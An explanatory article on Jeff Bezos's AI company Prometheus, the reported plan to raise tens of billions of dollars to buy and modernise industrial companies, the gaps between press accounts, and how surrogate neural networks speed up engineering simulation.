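# Jeff Bezos's plan to raise tens of billions of dollars to buy industrial companies and run them with AI

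## Prometheus and the kind of company it wants to buy

Prometheus is an AI company that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj. On 26 February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Prometheus was raising tens of billions of dollars to buy businesses that AI had disrupted and use AI to improve their margins, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus Seeks Billions to Reinvent Industrial Giants With AI*. The money would go into a separate fund or holding company (the acquisition vehicle), not the lab that develops the AI.

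The lab predates the plan to buy companies and has raised billions for its own work. Bezos and Bajaj say it aims to build an "artificial general engineer", meaning AI tools that can design and test physical products, from bridges to jet engines, and plan how to manufacture them. It had nothing on sale in June 2026, when Bezos told CNBC (2026) that early products would come but that it was too soon to say when.

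### The founders and the lab

Bezos started Amazon as an online bookshop in the 1990s and ran it until July 2021. He is still its executive chairman, and he also owns the rocket company Blue Origin. Bajaj has a doctorate in physical chemistry from MIT. He worked at Google X, Google's division for speculative projects, where he helped found the life-sciences business that became Verily. After working at the biotechnology company Grail, he co-founded Foresite Labs in 2018. Foresite Labs is an incubator, which starts companies around an idea and supports them until they can raise money and hire on their own. Bajaj's business career before Prometheus was mostly in biology and medicine rather than manufacturing.

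That incubator developed Prometheus in 2024 with the venture capital firm Arch, according to Foresite Labs' *Prometheus Raises $12 Billion at a $41 Billion Valuation*. In *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, 宇航猿 (2026) reports that the company was first called FL2024-008 Inc. Bezos also dates the work to late 2024, when he was a founding investor with no executive job. He told CNBC that he became so impressed with the work that he "couldn't sit on the sidelines", and he joined Bajaj as co-chief executive.

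The public first heard of the company on 17 November 2025, when The New York Times reported its name, leaders and $6.2 billion in funding, citing three people familiar with the company. The same day, Lichtenberg (2025) noted in *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again* that even its founding date and location were hard to find. For this reason, some later accounts give 2025 as the founding year, though the company was already about a year old in November 2025. It was called "Project Prometheus" until 2026, when it dropped "Project" from its name.

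Bezos and Bajaj said almost nothing about Prometheus until June 2026. Bezos then explained to CNBC that the story was leaking out anyway and that people had wrongly concluded the company was building robots. He said that he and Bajaj do not divide the job between them, and that Prometheus takes up most of his time. The company has no corporate ties to Amazon or Blue Origin, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*, although Bezos called Blue Origin a "case study for a customer". Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *Such A Funny Idea* that when an interviewer asked Bezos in November whether he would merge the three companies, he answered "I don't see that right now".

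The staff has grown quickly. WIRED's *Jeff Bezos’ New AI Venture Quietly Acquired an Agentic Computing Startup* put it at just over 100 in late November 2025. Bezos put it at about 150 in June 2026, spread across San Francisco, London and Zurich, and 宇航猿 puts it at about 250 in November. Many of the AI researchers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The best-known hire is Kyle Kosic, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, who led the construction of its Colossus supercomputer. He joined in early 2026 to run the lab's computing infrastructure.

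Prometheus gained one group of researchers by buying General Agents, a start-up that built agentic AI, meaning software that operates a computer by itself rather than only answering questions. Its co-founder, Sherjil Ozair, had worked at DeepMind and Tesla. WIRED found in Delaware corporate filings that Bajaj set up an entity to acquire the start-up the morning after a dinner in San Francisco, and that the entity and the start-up merged four days later. The price is unknown. General Agents is the only company Prometheus is known to have bought. Because it is a software firm, the purchase brought in people and code and sets no precedent for taking over a manufacturer.

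The other half of the workforce is less typical of an AI lab. 宇航猿 lists veterans of aerospace, chemistry, materials, marine and energy engineering, along with people from the games company Epic, the self-driving car company Waymo and the advanced technology arm of the Red Bull Formula 1 team. One engineer worked on NASA's Mars helicopter. In August 2026 the company leased about 9,300 square metres of a former steel site in West Oakland, California. It chose the site for its heavy-duty industrial power supply, which a company that only wrote software would have little use for.

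### The lab's own funding

A start-up usually raises money in rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. In each round investors buy new shares, and the price per share implies a value for the whole company. That value can exclude the new cash ("pre-money") or include it ("post-money"). Press reports often don't specify which value they are using, and in rounds as large as these the difference is many billions of dollars.

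Prometheus's $6.2 billion Series A became public in November 2025, and Bezos was its largest backer, according to Axios. The Financial Times first reported a valuation, about $30 billion, in its February 2026 article on the acquisition vehicle. Zawya and Wilkins, in *Jeff Bezos Gathering Money to Buy Companies Gutted by AI*, both describe this as the valuation before the $6.2 billion was added. If so, the company was worth roughly $36 billion after the investment, and the investors in the round held about 17% of it. Samaa TV says only that the company raised the money at a $30 billion valuation.

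Prometheus raised a larger sum in April 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that collects data on private companies. Sacra records a $10 billion round at a valuation of about $38 billion, with no lead investor, and lists JPMorgan and BlackRock among the participants. (Axios also names BlackRock, but The Daily Upside, citing the Financial Times, names Blackstone, a different firm.) On 11 June, the company announced a Series B of $12 billion at a valuation of about $41 billion. Axios lists JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global and Arch among the investors, and Bezos said that he had invested again.

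The April and June figures almost certainly describe one round. CNBC's interviewer said that the company was raising its Series B "to $12 billion", which fits a round that had reached $10 billion and then grew. The valuations also suggest a single round. If the $41 billion includes the new cash and all $12 billion was additional to April's $10 billion, the company would have been worth $29 billion just before the June round, about a quarter less than investors had agreed on two months earlier. Adding all three sums gives $28.2 billion, which probably counts $10 billion twice.

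That leaves $6.2 billion and $12 billion, or $18.2 billion in all. But according to 宇航猿, Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion, or $3.7 billion less, when he and Bajaj appeared at a conference of the news outlet Semafor on 17 November 2026. 宇航猿 also says the $12 billion includes some earlier funding arrangements. The totals would agree if $3.7 billion of the Series A money was counted again in the Series B figure, which can happen when early investors hold notes that turn into shares at the next round. Bezos may instead have counted only the money that had arrived, leaving out what investors had promised but not yet paid. Both explanations are guesses, and the $14.5 billion figure is secondhand.

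Even the lower total is very large for a company of this size. The Series B alone came to $80 million per employee, based on its June headcount. Bezos told CNBC that the money goes largely to computing power and creating training data, since nobody has collected the data the lab needs. He has chosen to share the cost with other investors, though he funded Blue Origin alone by selling Amazon shares (GeekWire, 2026).

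None of this money is for buying manufacturers. The lab and the acquisition vehicle are easy to confuse because they draw on similar investors. Sacra reports that the lab sought out private equity firms and state funds from the Middle East and Singapore. Bezos also went to those regions to raise money for the acquisition vehicle, according to a March Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. The article describes a target of $100 billion, then in early talks, which is about seven times what Bezos says the lab has raised.

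### Holding companies, buyouts, roll-ups and state funds

A holding company's main business is owning other companies. Berkshire Hathaway, which Warren Buffett built up over decades, owns the insurer Geico and the railway BNSF, among many others. Each has its own managers, and the profits go to the parent. A holding company can keep the companies it buys indefinitely.

In a private equity buyout, an investment fund buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, to improve it and sell it again. A fund might pay $100 million for a pump maker, with $40 million from its investors and $60 million from lenders. It would then spend some years raising the pump maker's profits before looking for a buyer. The sale matters as much as the improvement because the fund's investors expect their money back, typically within about ten years.

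In a roll-up, an owner buys many companies in one industry and runs them all by the same method. For example, an owner might buy thirty family-owned machine shops and give them a common system for ordering steel, quoting prices and scheduling work. Either a buyout fund or a holding company can do this, since the term describes what the owner does with the companies, not how the owner is financed.

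Samaa TV names the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority as a potential investor in Bezos's plans. The authority invests the emirate's oil wealth and is one of the largest sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by states. Such a fund would normally supply money to a buyout fund or a holding company and leave others to run the factories.

It is not yet clear which of these forms the acquisition vehicle would take. The Financial Times describes a holding company, while The Wall Street Journal calls it a fund and compares it with the world's largest buyout funds. Both also use the label "manufacturing transformation vehicle", which doesn't specify a structure. Among commentators, 宇航猿 repeats the nickname "industrial Berkshire", and The Daily Upside suggests a counterpart to the Vision funds of the Japanese investor SoftBank, which mostly bought minority stakes in technology companies.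 An owner like Berkshire could wait fifteen years for a redesigned production line to pay off, whereas a buyout fund would want to have sold the company by then. A minority shareholder might have no power to order the redesign at all.

### What counts as an industrial company

The Daily Upside's summary of the Financial Times's reporting lists industrial, engineering, design and manufacturing firms as targets. The Wall Street Journal's description is narrower and gives chipmaking, defence and aerospace as examples. 宇航猿 adds construction.

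Bezos's examples are of processes more than sectors. He told CNBC that there are thousands of manufacturing processes, including stamping, forging, casting, 3D printing, milling, lithography and hundreds of kinds of welding. Bajaj noted that the parts of an iPhone depend on methods of casting, or pouring molten metal into a mould, that go back to the Bronze Age. Lithography, which uses light to print a chip's circuits onto silicon, needs some of the most complicated machines ever built. Bezos mentioned ASML, the Dutch company that makes many of these machines, as a possible user of the lab's tools, but he did not name it as a company to buy.

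At the small end, an industrial company may be a foundry that does one thing. According to 宇航猿, Bezos described at the Semafor event how precision casting still works. Experienced workers study X-rays or scans of a finished part for cracks, add insulation at certain points of the mould, and try again until the cracks are gone. Many older plants lack even basic digital monitoring, so the knowledge stays with the people who do the work. A foundry like this might sell its castings to an aerospace supplier, which machines and assembles them into a larger unit for a jet engine maker. Bajaj told CNBC that developing a complex product of that kind takes many thousands of people a decade. Any company in this chain would fit the reported description.

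The phrase "disrupted by AI" suits some of these firms better than others. An engineering or design consultancy sells its engineers' hours, so its income is in danger if software can do in a day what used to take them months. A foundry sells metal parts, which software cannot cast, so its risk is more indirect. A rival with better tools may waste less metal, or win the next contract because it can deliver a new part sooner. A buyer of the consultancy would get skilled people and few machines, while a buyer of the foundry would get furnaces, long-standing customers and a great deal of know-how that nobody has written down.

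Bezos told CNBC that Prometheus "may buy parts of companies", which could mean a single division, such as the castings business of a larger group, or a minority stake.

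## What has been reported and what Bezos has confirmed

That remark is most of what Bezos has said publicly about the acquisition vehicle. Everything else reported, including both sums, comes from unnamed people and from documents written for investors. Journalists often agree to withhold sources' names because people who know about a private deal have usually promised to keep quiet. Their information can be accurate, but a reader cannot tell whether it came from an investor who had turned the deal down or from an adviser who would earn a fee if it went ahead.

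### February: tens of billions of dollars

The Financial Times first reported the plan on 26 February 2026. According to a Reuters summary on Zawya, Prometheus was in early discussions with several large sovereign wealth funds, including the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, about investing in a holding company. Bezos was also talking to Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, the largest bank in the United States. Any money from JPMorgan would come from the $10 billion fund for its Security and Resiliency Initiative, a programme to strengthen American supply chains in critical industries. The entire fund would cover a tenth of the $100 billion mentioned in later reports.

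The newspaper put the sum at "tens of billions of dollars" and named target industries but no companies. Wilkins describes the targets as makers of everything from jet engines to computer chips, and Samaa TV lists the same two industries.

Robert Nelsen, the founder of the venture capital firm Arch, spoke to the Financial Times under his own name. Wilkins quotes his prediction that Prometheus will become "one of the most important companies in the world". But Nelsen is hardly neutral, because Arch helped to develop Prometheus and has invested in it. His quoted remarks are also about the lab's work rather than the plan to buy manufacturers.

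Reuters could not immediately reach Bezos. It also wrote on LinkedIn to Sherjil Ozair and William Guss, whom it called the project's co-founders, and got no reply. Ozair had in fact co-founded General Agents, the start-up that Prometheus bought. The lack of a denial means little, because Reuters may not have reached anyone who could have given one.

### March: $100 billion and a set of investor documents

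Three weeks later, on 19 March, The Wall Street Journal published a much more specific figure. Bloomberg's same-day summary of the article, *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026), reports that Bezos was seeking $100 billion for a fund that would take over manufacturers and bring AI into them, and that in recent months he had met large asset managers, some of them on trips to the Middle East and Singapore. A spokesperson for Bezos did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's messages, according to Transport Topics' *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion for AI-Focused Manufacturing Fund*. Babu's short Reuters item, *Jeff Bezos aims to raise $100 billion to buy, revamp manufacturing firms*, called the discussions "early".

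The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the plan had grown, since "tens of billions" could mean $20 billion or $90 billion. A fund's target is also only what its organisers hope to raise, which may be far more than anyone has promised.

It is also unclear whether the $100 billion includes borrowed money. In the earlier example of the pump maker, lenders supplied 60% of the price. If Bezos raised $100 billion from investors and borrowed in the same proportion, he could spend $250 billion on companies. If the $100 billion already includes the loans, investors would supply only $40 billion, which would fit the Financial Times's "tens of billions". This is a guess, and neither newspaper's account confirms it.

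The Journal cited investor documents as well as unnamed people, so its report is the better supported of the two. The Free Press Journal's *Jeff Bezos Eyes $100 Billion Funding To AI-Power Global Manufacturing* traces the phrase "manufacturing transformation vehicle" to those documents, but the Financial Times had already used it in February, as Wilkins's summary shows. The two newspapers had probably seen the same documents or talked to people who had, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. It still suggests that someone had written a description of the vehicle for investors by late February. Such a document is a sales pitch, and the fund it describes may never raise the money.

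The Free Press Journal lists chipmaking, defence and aerospace as the target industries. Defence was the main addition, since chips and jet engines had already come up in February. Manufacturing Digital's *How Jeff Bezos is Raising US$100bn for AI Manufacturing* adds that JPMorgan was in preliminary talks to back the project through the same supply-chain initiative, and that David Limp, the chief executive of Blue Origin, had recently joined Prometheus's board. JPMorgan appeared among the lab's investors in June, but that doesn't show that the bank has invested in the acquisition vehicle.

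### What Axios could not find out

On 20 March, the day after the Journal's article, Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* cited its own unnamed sources, who confirmed that the fund was connected to Prometheus. They said Prometheus was working on the stages before production, such as prototyping, and on materials and other inputs rather than assembly robots. They also said it was not trying to automate factories and put their workers out of a job.

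This seems to conflict with the Journal's report that the fund would buy companies and use AI to "accelerate their path to automation". Both could be true, since Axios's sources were describing the lab and the Journal was describing the fund. The lab could make design tools while the fund bought robots for its factories from another supplier. But the two aims would lead an investor to different companies. Faster prototyping is most useful to a company that often designs new products, while a company that has made the same bracket for twenty years would gain more from robots.

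Axios's sources did not explain how the fund and the lab would be connected. Axios asked whether the fund was part of Prometheus, and whether Prometheus would supply the fund's companies with its technology, perhaps exclusively. If Prometheus owned the fund, the lab's shareholders would also own a share of the fund's companies and bear part of any losses. If the fund were separate, Bezos would be on both sides of the contract for the software, and the price would determine how profit was divided between the fund's investors and the lab's. An exclusive contract would help the fund's companies against their competitors, but the lab would lose most of its potential customers.

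Axios also asked whether the fund might take a large early stake in Blue Origin. In June it reported that Prometheus has no corporate ties to the rocket company, although Limp's seat on the board is a personal link. Another question was whether the fund would invest in Chinese manufacturers, including "dark factories", which are automated enough to run with the lights off. Owning Chinese factories and American defence suppliers in one portfolio would be very difficult politically.

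Axios likened the plan to a private equity roll-up and was sceptical about the sum, because SoftBank's Vision Fund was the only private investment vehicle that had ever raised about $100 billion.

### April: stakes instead of whole companies

The Financial Times reported on the subject again in April, this time covering the lab's own fundraising. The Daily Upside's *Getting Physical* summarises that article and describes a "parallel" holding company that was raising money separately from the lab to acquire stakes in industrial, engineering, design and manufacturing companies.

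The April version also changed the reason for choosing target companies, from AI in general having disrupted them to the lab's own technology being able to disrupt them. Prometheus would be developing the tools that threatened these businesses while its sister company bought into them. Wilkins had already described the February plan as "break it, then buy it", which fits the April version better.

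### June: Bezos speaks

Bezos and Bajaj gave their first interviews about Prometheus on 11 June, the day they announced the lab's Series B. David Faber of CNBC asked whether they would also be buying companies and, if so, whether Prometheus or a separate vehicle would do the investing. Bezos said yes, they might buy parts of companies that "could benefit from this technology" and then help them improve their manufacturing processes. He said it was premature to say much because the plan was "still in work", and he didn't say whether they would use a separate vehicle.

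Faber then suggested that this was a private equity approach, with a portfolio of companies that become more valuable as they adopt the technology. "I'm not sure I would frame it that way," Bezos replied, and again called it premature to discuss. He did not explain his objection. Private equity has a reputation for heavy borrowing, job cuts and quick resale, and he may have wanted to avoid those associations. He may also have meant that the vehicle would keep its companies indefinitely, as a holding company can.

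Bezos has confirmed that he is considering buying companies to improve how they make things, though he said only that he "may" do so. He has not confirmed the $100 billion, the investors, the industries or the holding company.

The founders told other journalists less that day. Both men declined to discuss the reported $100 billion effort with Axios, which now described it as an "affiliated" holding company for buying older industrial businesses. They also refused to discuss it with Semafor, according to *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026). Securities law may be part of the reason. American funds that raise money privately often can't advertise to the public, so lawyers tend to warn their managers against discussing them in interviews. A buyer also has a commercial reason to keep quiet, since owners will ask for a higher price if they know that someone with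 billions of dollars wants companies like theirs.

Hoffman wrote, without giving a source, that Bezos and Bajaj had been raising funds either to acquire existing industrial giants or to "build competitors from scratch". None of the earlier accounts mentions building new companies, which would be a very different business. A new company could design its factory around the lab's tools, and there would be no existing owner to pay. But it would start without customers or experienced workers, and in aerospace it would have to get its parts certified before it could sell them. It would also compete with the same manufacturers that the lab hopes to have as customers.

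### November: investing in customers

Bezos and Bajaj appeared together again on 17 November 2026, at Semafor's conference in Menlo Park, California. 宇航猿 reports that Bezos described manufacturing as a market worth tens of trillions of dollars. He said it could not become a "walled garden", a closed system in which one company decides who may take part, and that Prometheus would have to work openly with thousands of outside companies. It would provide tools and services, invest directly in some of the companies that used them, and share in their growth.

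If 宇航猿 has this right, it largely answers Axios's question about exclusivity, because a lab that wants thousands of outside customers can't reserve its tools for the companies it owns. In these remarks Prometheus itself is also the investor, whereas the earlier reports describe a separate holding company. The lab has raised far less than $100 billion and needs most of what it has raised for computing power and data, so any investments from its own funds would probably be small by comparison. Bezos may instead have been using "Prometheus" to mean both the lab and the holding company.

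The evidence for these remarks is thin. They appear in 宇航猿's Chinese article but not in Tiarsmith's account of the event or Faisal's *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO* (2026). Faisal's article is so similar to 宇航猿's, down to the "warm glow" of the company's website, that it may be partly based on it. 宇航猿 also has Bezos saying on stage that he couldn't sit on the sidelines and that reading a thousand books would not make him a gymnast, both of which he had told CNBC in June. Bezos may have repeated himself, or 宇航猿 may have mixed older material into the account of the event.

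At the conference, Bezos said he had nothing to announce when asked whether he would merge Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin, according to Tiarsmith. 宇航猿 puts the quotation at the end of its passage on the holding company, which makes it easy to misread as a comment on the acquisition vehicle.

### Where the accounts differ

| Date (2026) | Source | Sum | Targets | On the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
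| 26 February | Financial Times, via Zawya | Tens of billions of dollars | Companies affected by AI | No |
| 19 March | The Wall Street Journal, via The Free Press Journal | $100 billion | Manufacturers in chipmaking, defence and aerospace | No: unnamed people and investor documents |
| April | Financial Times, via The Daily Upside | No new figure | Stakes in companies that the lab's technology could disrupt | No |
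| 11 June | CNBC | None given | Parts of companies that could benefit from the technology | Yes, Bezos |
| 11 June | Hoffman, for Semafor | None given | Industrial giants, or new competitors to them | No: the founders declined to discuss it |
| 17 November | Semafor conference, via 宇航猿 | None given | Some of the companies that use the lab's tools | Reportedly, by Bezos on stage |

The accounts differ on whether the plan targets companies that AI has already harmed. In summarizing the same February article, PYMNTS writes of businesses "disrupted by AI", while Samaa TV writes of companies "expected to be reshaped by AI". The Journal lists industries without mentioning harm, and Bezos spoke only of companies that could benefit.

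The industries named don't easily fit the idea of buying companies that AI has already damaged. AI developers are among the chip industry's biggest customers, and it isn't obvious how AI could have reduced demand for jet engines. Prometheus's own technology can't have damaged many manufacturers either, since the lab had no public product and no announced customers, as Faisal noted in November. The description fits design and engineering consultancies better.

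"Harmed by AI" and "able to benefit from AI" can also describe the same company at different times. A castings supplier that would lose contracts to a better-equipped rival would also gain a lot from having the equipment first. The wording matters more for the price, because the owner of a company already losing contracts may sell cheaply, but the owner of a healthy aerospace supplier with a full order book has no reason to.

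The accounts also differ on how much control Bezos would have. The February and March reports are about buying companies. By April the word was "stakes", in June Bezos said "parts of companies", and in November he reportedly spoke of investing in some of the lab's customers. The plan seems to have become more modest, although the change may only reflect different people's choice of words. A "stake" can be 5% of a company or 95%, and "parts of companies" could include whole divisions, which the buyer would control completely.

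Usually a shareholder with more than half the votes can choose the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. That owner can order a factory to change its production line or hand over its data. A shareholder with 20% can ask for these things and may get a seat on the board, but the other shareholders can refuse. But the same money can buy small stakes in more or larger companies. Without borrowing, $100 billion would buy all of a group of companies worth $100 billion, or a fifth of a group worth $500 billion.

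Bezos's statement to CNBC is the best evidence of what he intends, because it is his own and CNBC published the transcript, but it is also the vaguest. The investor documents gave more detail about the size and the industries, but they date from March or earlier, before he described the plan as unfinished. It is reasonable to treat the $100 billion as an opening target from early 2026 rather than a description of the fund today.

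### No known purchase by December 2026

By early December 2026, more than nine months after the first report, there was no sign in the press of a closing, a named target or a purchase. A fund has a "closing" when investors sign binding commitments to supply money. Until then, they can walk away without paying anything. None of the reports describes anything beyond preliminary talks.

The lack of news is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Private funds can take commitments without announcing them, and Prometheus has already bought one company, General Agents, quietly. A large publicly traded manufacturer would have to tell its shareholders about a takeover, so a purchase of one of Hoffman's "industrial giants" would almost certainly be public by now, but a family-owned foundry could be sold without anyone outside the trade noticing.

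## How AI could design and test physical products

Bezos's ownership would help a manufacturer only if Prometheus's tools made it better at its work, and the founders have described the tools mainly in terms of speed. Bezos gave Axios the example of a customer asking a jet engine maker for the same engine with 10% more thrust. He said that could take ten years because an engine is so complex, and that he wants to get from idea to finished product at least ten times faster. He described to Hoffman turning ten years' work for 100 engineers into one year's work for 10, which would cut the labour a hundredfold, from 1,000 engineer-years to 10.

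Bajaj told CNBC that the "artificial general engineer" is a set of tools for human engineers, although the name suggests a single machine that does an engineer's whole job. In May, according to GeekWire, Bezos called it a "very, very modern version" of computer-aided design (CAD), the software in which engineers draw parts, and admitted that he was oversimplifying. He has also denied that the lab is building "world models", which predict how a scene will change and which developers often use to train robots. Axios thought the product looked like both a replacement for engineers and an assistant to them.

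### From requirement to production

A new product starts with a requirement. A customer might want a valve that passes 5 litres of water a second, withstands a certain pressure and weighs less than 3 kilograms. An engineer draws a shape in CAD, with exact dimensions for every surface, and then simulates it. The simulation software, called a solver, divides the valve and the water inside it into up to several million small cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how pressure, speed and stress vary from cell to cell. The engineer changes the shape and runs the solver again until the simulated valve meets the requirement.

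A workshop then builds a prototype, and technicians measure whether it behaves as the solver predicted. If it leaks, the engineer has to change the drawing. If a product's failure could kill people, as with an aircraft part, a regulator usually has to certify the design, which means more tests. The manufacturer must also work out how to produce thousands of copies, including which alloy to use, how to cast it and what to machine afterwards. This can also force a redesign, because a shape that controls water very well may be impossible to cast.

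Prometheus aims to cover most of this loop. Quartz (2026) reports that Bajaj told The Wall Street Journal the lab was approaching the problem "end to end", from the first design decisions to how a factory makes the product. SiliconANGLE describes a narrower focus on prototyping and other pre-production work. Both descriptions could be accurate if the lab wants to predict the later steps on a computer while the design is still easy to change. Bezos told CNBC that faster development requires simulating the manufacturing processes as well as the physics of the product. With such a simulation, an engineer could learn on the first day that molten metal won't fill a thin corner of the mould.

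Neither founder has proposed skipping certification. Bezos told CNBC that he is glad bridges, aircraft and drugs must meet safety standards, and that he expects similar rules to apply at some point to tools built with AI.

The lab has not disclosed how its technology works. 宇航猿 describes surrogate models, a single model covering several kinds of physics, and AI agents working with simulation and CAD software, but gives no source. The description is plausible because surrogate models are a standard way to speed up simulation, and faster simulation is the only technical result Bezos claimed in June.

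### How a surrogate model works

A surrogate model is a neural network that quickly predicts what a slow solver would compute. Its input describes the design and the conditions it will face. For the valve, this could be a few numbers, such as the width of the opening, the thickness of the wall and the water pressure, or thousands of points on the surface of the CAD model. The output might be one number, such as the pressure lost as water passes through, or a full map of the stress in the metal, which is harder to predict but shows where the valve would crack.

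To train the network, engineers first run the solver on a set of *N* designs and save the results. The network begins with random internal settings, called weights, so its first predictions are useless. A training program measures how wrong they are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. It is looking for the weights θ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

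$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert R(f_\theta(x_j))\rVert^2$$

In the first half, *x* is a design, *y* is the solver's result for it and *f* is the network's prediction. If the solver gives a pressure loss of 50 kilopascals and the network predicts 47, the difference is 3, and that design adds its square, 9, to the sum. Engineers test the network on designs kept out of the training set, because it can do well on designs it has memorised and badly on new ones.

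The second half penalises predictions that break the laws of physics. Water can't vanish inside a valve, so a prediction that 5 litres enter each second and 4.8 litres leave must be wrong. *R* measures the mismatch, here 0.2 litres per second, and λ sets how heavily it counts against the network. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty. The program can calculate the penalty even for designs that nobody has run through the solver, so the network can learn something from them with little computation.

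Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis made this approach popular with *Physics-informed neural networks* (2019), but it has not replaced ordinary training. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021), Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that these networks learned simple problems well but could fail on slightly harder ones, because the penalty made good weights much more difficult to find.

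Once trained, a surrogate can often make a prediction in less than a second because it only carries out a fixed series of multiplications. But a surrogate trained only on a solver's results will reproduce the solver's errors. If the solver models turbulent water badly, the surrogate's predictions will be wrong in the same way, and engineers will discover this only by measuring a real valve.

### Searching 10,000 designs

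Suppose an engineer wants to compare 10,000 valve designs and the solver needs 10 hours for each. Running all of them would take 100,000 hours of computing. The engineer could instead run 500, which would take 5,000 hours, and train a surrogate on the results. The surrogate would rank all 10,000 designs in a few hours at most, and the solver would check the best 20 in another 200 hours. Leaving out the surrogate's running time, the total is 5,200 hours, about 5% of the original. With 100 computers sharing the work, the wait would fall from six weeks to just over two days.

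An AI agent could carry out this search without an engineer choosing each design. Starting from the written requirement, it would write a short program that draws a valve from a dozen adjustable dimensions. It would send a set of dimensions to the surrogate, and if the predicted stress was too high in one wall, it would thicken that wall and try again. After several thousand attempts, it would send the most promising designs to the solver and show the engineer the ones that passed.

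The solver's check at the end is essential because some of the surrogate's 10,000 predictions will be too favourable, and those designs are the most likely to rank highest. Engineers often add the checked designs to the training data and search again, which corrects the surrogate in the region where the best designs seem to be.

The 19-fold saving also depends on a comparison that favours the surrogate, since no competent engineer would run all 10,000 designs through the solver. Older optimisation software uses the results so far to choose the next design, and it might find a good valve after 300 simulations, or 3,000 hours, which is less time than the surrogate needs for a single valve. But designing two similar valves would take 6,000 hours with the older software and 5,400 with the surrogate, which needs no new training for the second valve. A surrogate is a better investment for a company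 that designs many variations on one product than for one that rarely designs similar products.

### What published tests have found

Wu, Luo and colleagues tested a surrogate on cars and wing sections in *Transolver* (2024). Its drag estimates were off by about 1% on average for cars similar to those in its training data. Its lift estimates for wing sections were off by about 10%, rising to about 30% at airspeeds outside the range it had trained on.

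Despite an error of 30%, the surrogate ranked the wing sections by lift almost perfectly. In a search, the order matters more than the exact values, since the solver will recalculate the leading designs. This ranking was fairly easy, though, because a wing's lift depends heavily on its angle to the air, and the angles varied a lot. Choosing between two good valves that differ by 2% is much harder. An unfamiliar shape is also riskier than an unfamiliar speed, because air or water may flow around it in a way that never occurred in the training data.

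The obvious remedy is to train on more shapes, which takes a lot of computing. Elrefaie, Morar and colleagues simulated the airflow around 8,000 car designs for the dataset *DrivAerNet++* (2024). This took about 3 million processor-hours, or roughly 375 per car, and covered only car aerodynamics. A surrogate for crash safety would need different simulations, as would one for valves.

Published speed-ups also call for some caution. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 papers they found that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) had compared the new method with a weak competitor. Some had chosen a slow solver when a much faster one was available. Others had run the solver at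 far higher accuracy than the neural network achieved, which slowed the solver down. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers tended not to publish their failures.

Factories use commercial software that handles almost any shape, not the fastest solvers in the research literature, so a baseline that is weak by academic standards may be close to what an engineer uses today. A surrogate that beats that baseline could therefore still be useful to the engineer, though the factory could get some of the same benefit by buying a better solver.

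宇航猿 notes that setting up a physics simulation, before running it, often takes days or weeks. An engineer has to clean up the CAD model, divide it into cells and specify the conditions at every boundary. An agent that did this reliably would save time even if it then used an ordinary solver. In the valve example, cutting the setup from two weeks to an hour would matter more to most engineers than cutting the run from 10 hours to one second.

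### Prometheus's own results

Bezos told CNBC in June that, in internal benchmarks, the team could do some simulations "much faster" than with traditional techniques. He didn't say which simulations, how much faster or which techniques, so the claim can't be compared with the published results.

According to Tiarsmith, Bezos said at the Semafor conference in November that Prometheus's tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours, work that would take a team of 10 to 20 people months. 宇航猿 adds valves and puts the usual time at six to nine months. By those figures, the tools were about 365 to 550 times faster, far more than the tenfold improvement Bezos is promising for the whole loop.

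The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing what work the 12 hours covered. A team's six to nine months may include agreeing on the requirement, building test versions and fixing what went wrong. If the 12 hours cover only the computer's work on a finished requirement, the two figures measure different jobs. 宇航猿 gives no indication that anyone manufactured the designs and measured how they performed, or that an outside engineer examined them.

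The choice of analog chips also helps, because they are a favourable case for automation and a commercially useful one. These chips handle continuous signals, such as sound or radio waves, instead of ones and zeros, and specialists still do much of the design by manual adjustment. But engineers have had good circuit simulators for decades, so a computer can try an enormous number of versions and score each one fairly accurately. Success with analog chips is weaker evidence that AI could design a turbine blade, where heat, vibration and airflow all affect one another.

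宇航猿 also describes a test by a Prometheus engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter. The engineer used a single prompt to ask the system to redesign the aircraft. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors on one axis spinning in opposite directions. It chose the two-rotor layout, which NASA built, and calculated details such as blade width for the thin Martian air. It asked questions when the engineer's intention was unclear.

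This is an impressive demonstration of the whole process, from a sentence to a set of dimensions, but it is weaker evidence of invention. The design of NASA's famous helicopter, Ingenuity, appears in papers, news articles and encyclopedias, so any model trained on general text would probably have come across it. The blade calculations are harder to explain this way, but NASA published many of those details as well. A better test would be to design an aircraft that nobody has built, then try a prototype in a low-pressure chamber.

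Trials at Blue Origin could eventually provide that kind of evidence. 宇航猿 reports that the rocket company is privately testing the tools on two projects, but the report does not name the projects or give any results. Blue Origin builds and tests its own hardware, so its engineers can check whether the predictions were right. But Bezos owns the company and said in May, before any trial was public, that the tools would help it "immensely", so an order from an engine maker unconnected to him would be more convincing.

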